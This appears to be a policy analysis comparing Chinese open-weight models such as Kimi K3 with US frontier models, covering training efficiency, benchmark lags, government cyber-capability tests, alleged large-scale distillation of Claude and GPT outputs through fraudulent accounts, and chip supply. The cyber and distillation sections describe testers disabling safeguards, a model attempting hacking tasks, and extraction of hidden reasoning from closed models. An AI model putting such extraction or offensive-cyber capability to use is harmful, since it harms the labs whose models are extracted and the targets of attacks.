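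The first change is to attention memory. V3 compressed this memory, but it still grew with the length of the text. In three of every four attention layers, K3 instead uses a fixed-size memory and overwrites parts of it as it processes the text. In an earlier experimental model, this cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster on inputs of a million tokens.

The second change affects how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, so any one layer's contribution gets diluted in a deep network. K3's layers can draw selectively on groups of earlier layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute. That is a 1.25-fold gain in efficiency, so if the gains multiply, the other improvements must account for a factor of two.

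A 2.5-fold gain in a year is smaller than the fourfold yearly fall in costs that Amodei had guessed was normal, so K3's efficiency can be explained without a breakthrough.

Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data or methods at launch, so any figure for its training compute involves guesswork. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, pretraining took:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

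That is almost the same as V4 Pro's total. At the speed of V3's chips, it comes to about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. Like V3's reported cost, this would cover only the final training run.

Moonshot was clearly short of chips. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines. He suggests that Chinese labs can use a larger share of their chips for training because they have had fewer customers. That advantage may not last. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of K3's launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

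K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It wrote a lot before answering, so it was not especially cheap to use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its main index, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes "substantially larger post-training compute" and reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work, but gives no totals. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the model's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens are the same as those of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half those of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot published both models' weights as promised, K3's on 27 July and K3.1 Pro's on 4 November.

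### General tests

K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The best open-weight model until then, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on a later, harder version of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. K3 scored 44 on this version (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so three months of extra post-training added 11 points.

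Estimates of how far behind K3 was at release range from six weeks to six months. The commentator scaling01 (2026) used two different indices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and got both the shortest estimate and one of the longest. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, and Lambert each gave a figure based on overall judgement.

| Source | Basis | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|
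| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 1.5 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| Interconnects | Judgement | 3 to 5 months |
| scaling01 | Own estimate of K3's ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| thezvi | Judgement | At least 4 months, probably 6 |

scaling01 trusts the ECI more. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which makes it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for K3 at the time, so scaling01 calculated one from the available benchmark results and got 155.5, with a likely range of 153.9 to 158.2.

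If that estimate is right, K3 was a smaller advance than it seemed. Epoch AI had scored Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 in April. K3's gain of 3.9 points in 87 days works out to about 16 points a year, compared with about 14 for the frontier.

Raschka counts 95 days from the release of GPT-5.5 to the publication of K3's weights, but Moonshot had already been selling access to K3 for 11 days by then. The date a Chinese lab first offers a model better shows what the lab can do. Counting to that date, K3 was 84 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind instead of 64.

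K3.1 Pro didn't stay that close. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within a week of its weights being published, Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174. Fable 5 had scored 160 when it came out in June, so the US frontier had risen 14 points in about five months, a gain that had previously taken a year.

A three-month lag now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, closer to Fable 5's June score of 323 than to Fable 5.2's 368. On 3 December, though, it was still only 93 days behind.

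### Cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

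The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps by itself. One network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. UK AISI treats this evidence as weaker than the results from short tasks because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

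The Chinese models were also cheaper to run. One full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

The two governments tested K3 together, and UK AISI and CAISI published the findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The average of 76% for the top US models comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

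| Test | GLM-5.2 | K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks reaching the most serious level (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs (of 10) | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited what the testers could run. The testers turned off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get weaker performance from those models than the testers measured. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

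UK AISI and CAISI did not use these scores to estimate how many months K3 was behind. But K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, and UK AISI had found that GLM-5.2 matched American models from February on short tasks and from November on long ones. K3 was therefore probably less than six months behind on short tasks and less than eight months behind on long ones. The difference in scores looks so large partly because the best models had just improved sharply. UK AISI counted Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest advances in cyber ability it had seen.

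On the version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber tests, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind as of 16 October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI and UK AISI measured the lag from different dates, which makes Epoch AI's figure look worse. Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 was released. Counted from its release, GLM-5.3 was about four or five months behind, much like GLM-5.2 on the short tasks.

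The cyber lag at release has therefore been about two months longer than the lag Raschka measures on general tests, but about the same as the lag scaling01 estimates from the ECI. Whether Chinese models are unusually weak at hacking depends on which general index better reflects overall ability, though K3 clearly did worse on ExploitBench than its third place on the Intelligence Index would suggest.

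A model several months behind can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability

CAISI was winding down its public reports when K3.1 Pro came out, and the available cyber scores come from Artificial Analysis and Moonshot. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

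K3.1 Pro made that gain even though Moonshot had tried to limit it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during post-training. It traced the ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

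Moonshot then ran an internal test of hacking ability on versions trained with and without the removed material. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the filtered one 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the published model still solves most of the tasks. Maier notes that nobody outside Moonshot can check these figures.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It said K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls of its own, covering AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

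Testers who download K3.1 Pro can measure only the filtered version. Moonshot has trained a stronger one, and the Chinese government could presumably get it. Tests of published Chinese weights therefore probably overstate how far China lags in cyber capability.

### Why the lag differs by skill

K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same pretraining, so comparing them shows which skills respond most to extra post-training. Franzen lists Artificial Analysis's scores for both:

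| Test | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming in a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 23% | 25% |

The largest gains came on tasks where a model takes many actions and a program can check the result. Labs can build or buy practice environments for these tasks. Specialist knowledge improved much less, as it had with R1. That knowledge comes from pretraining, where the leading US labs may have a greater advantage. Similarly, thezvi judged K3 closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining.

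The gains can also be narrow. In Moonshot's own results, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On a scientific version of the same benchmark it scored 38.1%, against 68.1% for Astra.

The 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results when it launched K3 also favoured some skills over others. By scaling01's count, 12 tested agent tasks, 12 vision, 8 coding, and 3 knowledge and reasoning. None tested hacking or very long texts, and they included little serious mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and beat Fable 5 on 12.

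Results were less favorable on tests outside that selection. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Open-weight models also trail by about seven months on a test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that involves assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

This explanation doesn't fully fit hacking, because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Chinese labs could probably raise their cyber scores quickly if they wanted to. K3.1 Pro's score rose from 41% to 64% even though the company was trying to hold it down.

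The length of a task matters too, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose that all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and that a run ended at the first failure. A model that passes each step with probability p would then finish with probability p^32. K3 finished one run in ten and the best US model seven, so:

p = 0.1^(1/32) ≈ 0.93 for K3

p = 0.7^(1/32) ≈ 0.99 for the best US model

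A difference of six percentage points on each step would make one model seven times as likely as the other to finish. Ten runs are too few for an exact comparison, and real steps are not equally hard. GLM-5.2, for example, kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping to a long plan.

Long tasks are not always a weakness for K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on an office-work benchmark in which models had to produce spreadsheets, presentations and designs from large collections of files that the company keeps private. K3 spent almost an hour on each task and came second with 1543 points, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.6, scored 816.

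This is also an exception to the rule that Chinese models do worse on private tests. Moonshot's customers pay for office work, so the company had good reason to train for it even without seeing the questions. Mistakes also matter less in office work than in cyberattacks, since a report with one mistake can still earn most of the marks, while a missed step can make an attack fail.

### Unreleased US models

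A US lab can use a model for months before the public gets one about as strong. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the final version. Anthropic gave a limited group of outsiders access on 7 April. The public got access to Fable 5 on 9 June. Its ECI score is 160, compared with an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview.

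For 105 days, Anthropic had a model much more capable than any that public comparisons could include. Any lag measured from Fable 5's release leaves those days out. scaling01 suspected that K3 seemed to catch up in July because US labs were holding back their strongest models, and the frontier has risen since then, which supports this.

Chinese labs also use their models before releasing them. In the last stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of Moonshot's work on optimising chip code. But scaling01 thinks US labs test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the true lag.

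The forward-looking lag, counted from the date a lab could have published the weights, is the more useful measure of what withholding them achieves. For Mythos Preview, it runs from 7 April until Chinese labs reach its level themselves.

scaling01 estimated that time in July by fitting straight lines to past ECI scores and extending them to 161:

| Trend | Reaches 161 | Lag from 7 April | Likely range |
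|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months | 7.1 to 10.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months | 6.6 to 12.5 |
| Best Chinese models overall | 7 March 2027 | 11 months | 8.7 to 14.4 |

A quick calculation gives nearly the same date for Moonshot. Its scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, and K3 was 5.5 points short:

5.5 / 13.8 × 12 ≈ 4.8 months

That leads from 16 July to about 9 December, two weeks earlier than the fitted line because K3 was slightly above Moonshot's trend.

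Moonshot's measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. If Moonshot reached the level on 23 December, it would be 10 months behind Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview, 8.6 months behind the limited release and 6.5 months behind Fable 5.

Moonshot beat the forecast on the Progress Index. K3.1 Pro scored 337, well above Fable 5's 323, and Moonshot released it on 23 October, two months before the forecast date. It came 136 days after Fable 5, close to the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. If Mythos Preview is about as capable as Fable 5 on these tests, its forward-looking lag was at most six and a half months. But the forecast was for the ECI, and K3's results suggest that Moonshot's models do relatively better on Artificial Analysis's tests.

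No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index by October, more than six months after Anthropic's limited release. Mythos Preview scores 165, five points above GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index at that time.

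## Distillation: learning from the outputs of withheld models

Chinese labs could get answers from Claude and GPT-5 even though they could not download the models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government say that several Chinese labs collected millions of these answers and trained their own models on them. If those answers account for much of China's recent progress, that progress is weaker evidence that a major power can reach the frontier on its own.

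### Distillation with and without weights

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to transfer the abilities of several large models to one smaller model. According to Quanta Magazine, they wanted to fix a weakness in ordinary training, which treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A trained model has learned that some wrong answers are better than others. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 20% and everything else 10%. A student model trained on those probabilities learns both that Canberra is right and that Sydney is more plausible than other wrong answers.

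Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can read off the probability of every possible next token. The student's training then tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, where p(v) is the teacher's probability and q(v) the student's. Suppose the student gives Canberra 50%, Sydney 25% and everything else, treated here as one token, 25%:

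0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.10

The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert points out that this rules out distillation in the original sense, where the student model learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Instead, the student gets one token at a time, drawn at random from those probabilities, and the loss is −ln q(v), where q(v) is the probability the student gave to that token. With enough samples the student still moves towards the teacher's probabilities, but it takes about 900 draws to estimate a probability of 10% to within one percentage point, whereas anyone with the weights can compute the exact number immediately.

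Sampled text is still valuable because it contains complete solutions. A student model can learn from it how to break up a programming job or when to run a test, but not reasoning that the service hides or skills that the teacher model was never prompted to use.

A lab that holds the teacher's weights can also have the student write its own answer and the teacher rate every token of it. Lambert reports in a Substack post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that post-training increasingly depends on this technique. A teacher and student from different companies usually split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the Nous Research forum, describes ways around this.

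A lab without the weights can instead send its own model's answers to a stronger model for grading, which scaling01 also counts as distillation. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, explains that this is useful when answers are hard to check. Checking a sum takes little ability, but judging whether a model has correctly converted a whole program to another programming language takes a very capable grader. Grading transfers little beyond the stronger model's judgement, so the lab's model still has to find good answers by trial and error, on the lab's own chips.

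### The charges by OpenAI and Anthropic

In January 2025, after R1's release, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking the reasoning that OpenAI hid from o1's users. In a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract American capabilities, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee, which quotes the memo.

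In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and tool use. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers. It also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

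Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing the underlying records. It says that request data led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity. It also says that it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

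On 23 April 2026, the White House also accused mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, in a memo from its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He warned that distillation lets these groups release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

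OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their logs, but there are also traces of distillation in the Chinese models. Some of them call themselves Claude, which natolambert attributes to training on Claude's text. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study that ranked models by signs of distillation and found Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 at or near the top. It also cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. It is hard to doubt that large-scale distillation took place, but traces like these don't show how much it helped.

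### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew about it. It lists the American models allegedly used and puts the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is vaguer than Anthropic's count.

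The agencies list a dozen American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Most of those models did not exist when V3 and R1 came out in December 2024 and January 2025. GPT-5, for instance, appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. Either way, the list can't explain how DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly, and o1 is not on it.

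The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. However, DeepSeek had disclosed that the figure excluded research on data.

The most striking claim about Moonshot is that it took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kratsios had already made a similar accusation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3, and Anthropic had suspended access for part of that time. A model of K3's size takes longer than that to pretrain, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. natolambert thinks they probably had no effect on K3. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model.

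### The replies

DeepSeek gave its most direct answer during peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3 was pretrained on text from the web, which would have included AI-written text.

DeepSeek's published account of its method supports the first part, since R1-Zero was trained without worked solutions to copy. The statement does not cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did later.

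None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander", as quoted in the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's AI progress to its own science and technology. Neither reply addresses the account data that Anthropic described.

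### The exchanges beside a training set

R1's fine-tuning set is a useful yardstick. It had about 800,000 examples and, by an Epoch AI estimate that CNAS cites, 6.4 billion tokens, or 8,000 per example. In Interconnects Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange with Claude, which gives these totals:

| Lab | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Multiple of R1's 800,000 examples | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
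|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February 2026) | 150,000 | 0.2 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot (February 2026) | 3.4 million | 4 | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax (February 2026) | 13 million | 16 | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot (September 2026) | 23 million | 29 | 230 to 575 billion |

Lambert puts the February total at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens and thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. But even 400 billion tokens would be only about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro.

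A third of Lambert's range for the total is 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, so CNAS overstates the gap when it writes that even a third would exceed the set by orders of magnitude. Dividing the total into thirds also hides how unequal the shares were. DeepSeek, the company that American politicians mention most, had fewer exchanges than R1 had fine-tuning examples. Those exchanges would also have covered little of the grading, because R1-Zero alone generated about 5.3 million answers in training. Lambert thinks a small team at DeepSeek was running an experiment.

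These are only the exchanges Anthropic detected, and the labs may have used other American models as much or more. But a lab throws away many of the answers it collects, and some of the rest may be useless. Lambert notes that outputs from a particular teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

CNAS also argues that competitive companies would hardly have invested so much in distillation if it weren't worthwhile. But the outputs are cheap enough that a lab with hundreds of millions of dollars could reasonably buy them for a modest gain. At $20 per million tokens, the output price of Claude Opus 5.5, even 400 billion tokens would cost $8 million.

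### How much distillation explains

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to a leading Chinese model. According to CNAS, this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The nearest thing to a controlled test comes from DeepSeek's small Qwen models, which did far better at maths after training on R1's answers than after reinforcement learning alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several of these students with their teacher:

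| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Distillation into a much smaller model preserved maths ability far better than scientific knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that it gave a several-fold saving in pretraining compute on the science test and a saving orders of magnitude larger on the maths test. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI weakly favours an estimate of a several-fold saving. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1.

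These student models had an unusually good source, because R1's reasoning was readable, while Claude's is mostly hidden. They were also much weaker than their teacher, so they could improve more from distillation than a model from a lab like Moonshot could.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on 15 July 2026 that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China and could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports his remarks and the company's call for tighter export controls. Anthropic had argued in February that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are, and that chip limits also restrict distillation because a lab needs chips to train on the outputs it collects.

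Chhabra's figures imply that distillation halved the American lead. Amodei's guess that the cost of a given level of performance falls fourfold a year allows a rough check. At that rate, a twofold saving in compute equals six months of progress and a 2.8-fold saving equals nine, so Chhabra's estimate fits the lower end of Epoch AI's "several-fold". The check assumes that compute is the main constraint on Chinese labs, and it rests on two guesses, one of them from Chhabra's employer.

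Lambert thinks the effect is much smaller. He calls Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese labs' post-training or that its effect would show up clearly in the lag. His main reason is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to generate the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.

Posting later as natolambert, he says distillation helps most at the start of post-training, especially in a new field. A lab that is weak at physics research, for example, could use a stronger model's solutions to get started, but would still have "A TON of work" to do to reach the level of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He also finds that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model rather than the strongest available. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise considers distilled data a good starting point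 for training a reasoning model but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

Lambert saw K3 as confirmation. When the model came out, he wrote in Interconnects that distillation contributed to it "at most to a relatively small degree". He based that judgement on the model's quality, not on its training data.

The efficiency explanation is easier to check because the Chinese labs publish their designs. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that the labs had cut the computation for attention by an order of magnitude because they were short of chips. But American labs can read about these methods too, and Epoch AI argues that a gain available to both sides leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Distillation is different because the lab that is behind gains more from it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows such a gap considerably without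 closing it.

Some people look for evidence of distillation in what Chinese models are good and bad at. The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block hacking requests, so a set of Claude's answers would contain little about it. That is possible, but K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking three months later, even though Moonshot had removed security tasks from its training. CNAS warns that a lab's own priorities can produce the same pattern of strengths as distillation.

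scaling01 finds that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since some time between August and October 2025, roughly when several of the alleged distillation campaigns were under way. The timing suggests that distillation helped, but this evidence is also inconclusive, because catching up may be easier than leading and the index favours skills that labs can train for directly.

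A distilled model need not stay behind its teacher. The White House memo said that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. Lambert gives an American example, Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes this largely to good distillation from Opus.

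Distillation probably contributed very little to R1 and more to the progress since mid-2025, when labs began to train models for long programming tasks and Claude's outputs were especially useful for training. Chhabra's figure of six to nine months is best read as an upper estimate, because it comes from an interested party and labs would still have to do most of the work Lambert describes even with perfect access to Claude.

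### The delay of GLM-5.5

By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, which gave outsiders a partial natural experiment on how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too.

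The sources are anonymous, and Z.ai did not immediately comment. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's previous models, which could delay it for ordinary engineering reasons. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and the new American limits on overseas computing took effect on the 19th of that month.

The reported schedule partly separates the effects of the safeguards from those of the computing limits. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, and the source blamed the computing limits for a possible further slip into 2027. So the safeguards account for part of a delay of a month or two. If that is right, American models' outputs helped Z.ai keep to its schedule, but it could continue without them. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.4 on 23 November, and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size.

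Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. Safeguards at two companies therefore show only what happens when distillation becomes less convenient, not what would happen if labs lost access entirely. The Interconnected newsletter article *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent loss of access would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent labs most because large technology companies have more data of their own.

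### Lags when outputs are for sale

All the lags were measured while American companies withheld their best weights but sold the outputs. If Lambert is right, withholding the outputs too would have made little difference, and the lags fairly indicate what Chinese labs can do alone. If Chhabra is right, withholding both would have left China a year or more behind, and the measured lags show only how much the weights would add for a competitor that already has the outputs.

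A large effect from distillation would suggest that the weights are more valuable, because a lab that held them could read the model's hidden reasoning and train on its full output probabilities. If restricted access to Claude's text saved Chinese labs six months, publishing the weights could have helped them more than their lag behind US labs suggests.

Withholding a model's outputs for long is much harder than withholding its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling outputs, and Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling them. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview, but only two months later it put the similar Fable 5 on general sale.

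## Chips: how Chinese labs got computing power, and the November 2026 rule

A lab that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. Chinese labs bought some chips before the controls applied and many more that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. Since December 2025 they have also bought a few under licence. The rest of their computing power comes from smuggled chips, chips made in China, and American chips they rent abroad.

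The mix of sources matters for step 2 of the argument, that China trained its models in spite of the chip controls. If Chinese labs got half of their computing power by getting around the controls, their record is poor evidence of what tight controls would do.

### Where the chips came from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of computation. The figures below come from Epoch AI, from Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, and from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

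| Kind of chip | Estimate | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips sold legally, mostly H800s and H20s | About 1 million chips | 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia H200s sold under licence | About 40,000 chips | December 2025 to November 2026 | Grunewald |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's Ascend 910B | 200,000 chips | 2024 | Epoch AI |
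| Chips rented through the cloud | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | – | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |

The table leaves out chips bought before October 2022. The best of these were A100s, each about a third as fast as an H100. The lower estimate of DeepSeek's whole stock, about 20,000 A100s, is equivalent to only 6,300 H100s.

A million legal Nvidia chips also provide less training power than it might seem. The H800 has needed a licence since October 2023, so most of the chips delivered in 2024 were probably H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A million H20s would train a model about as fast as 150,000 H100s. H20s are much better at running models than at training them, because they read from memory slightly faster than H100s, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text.

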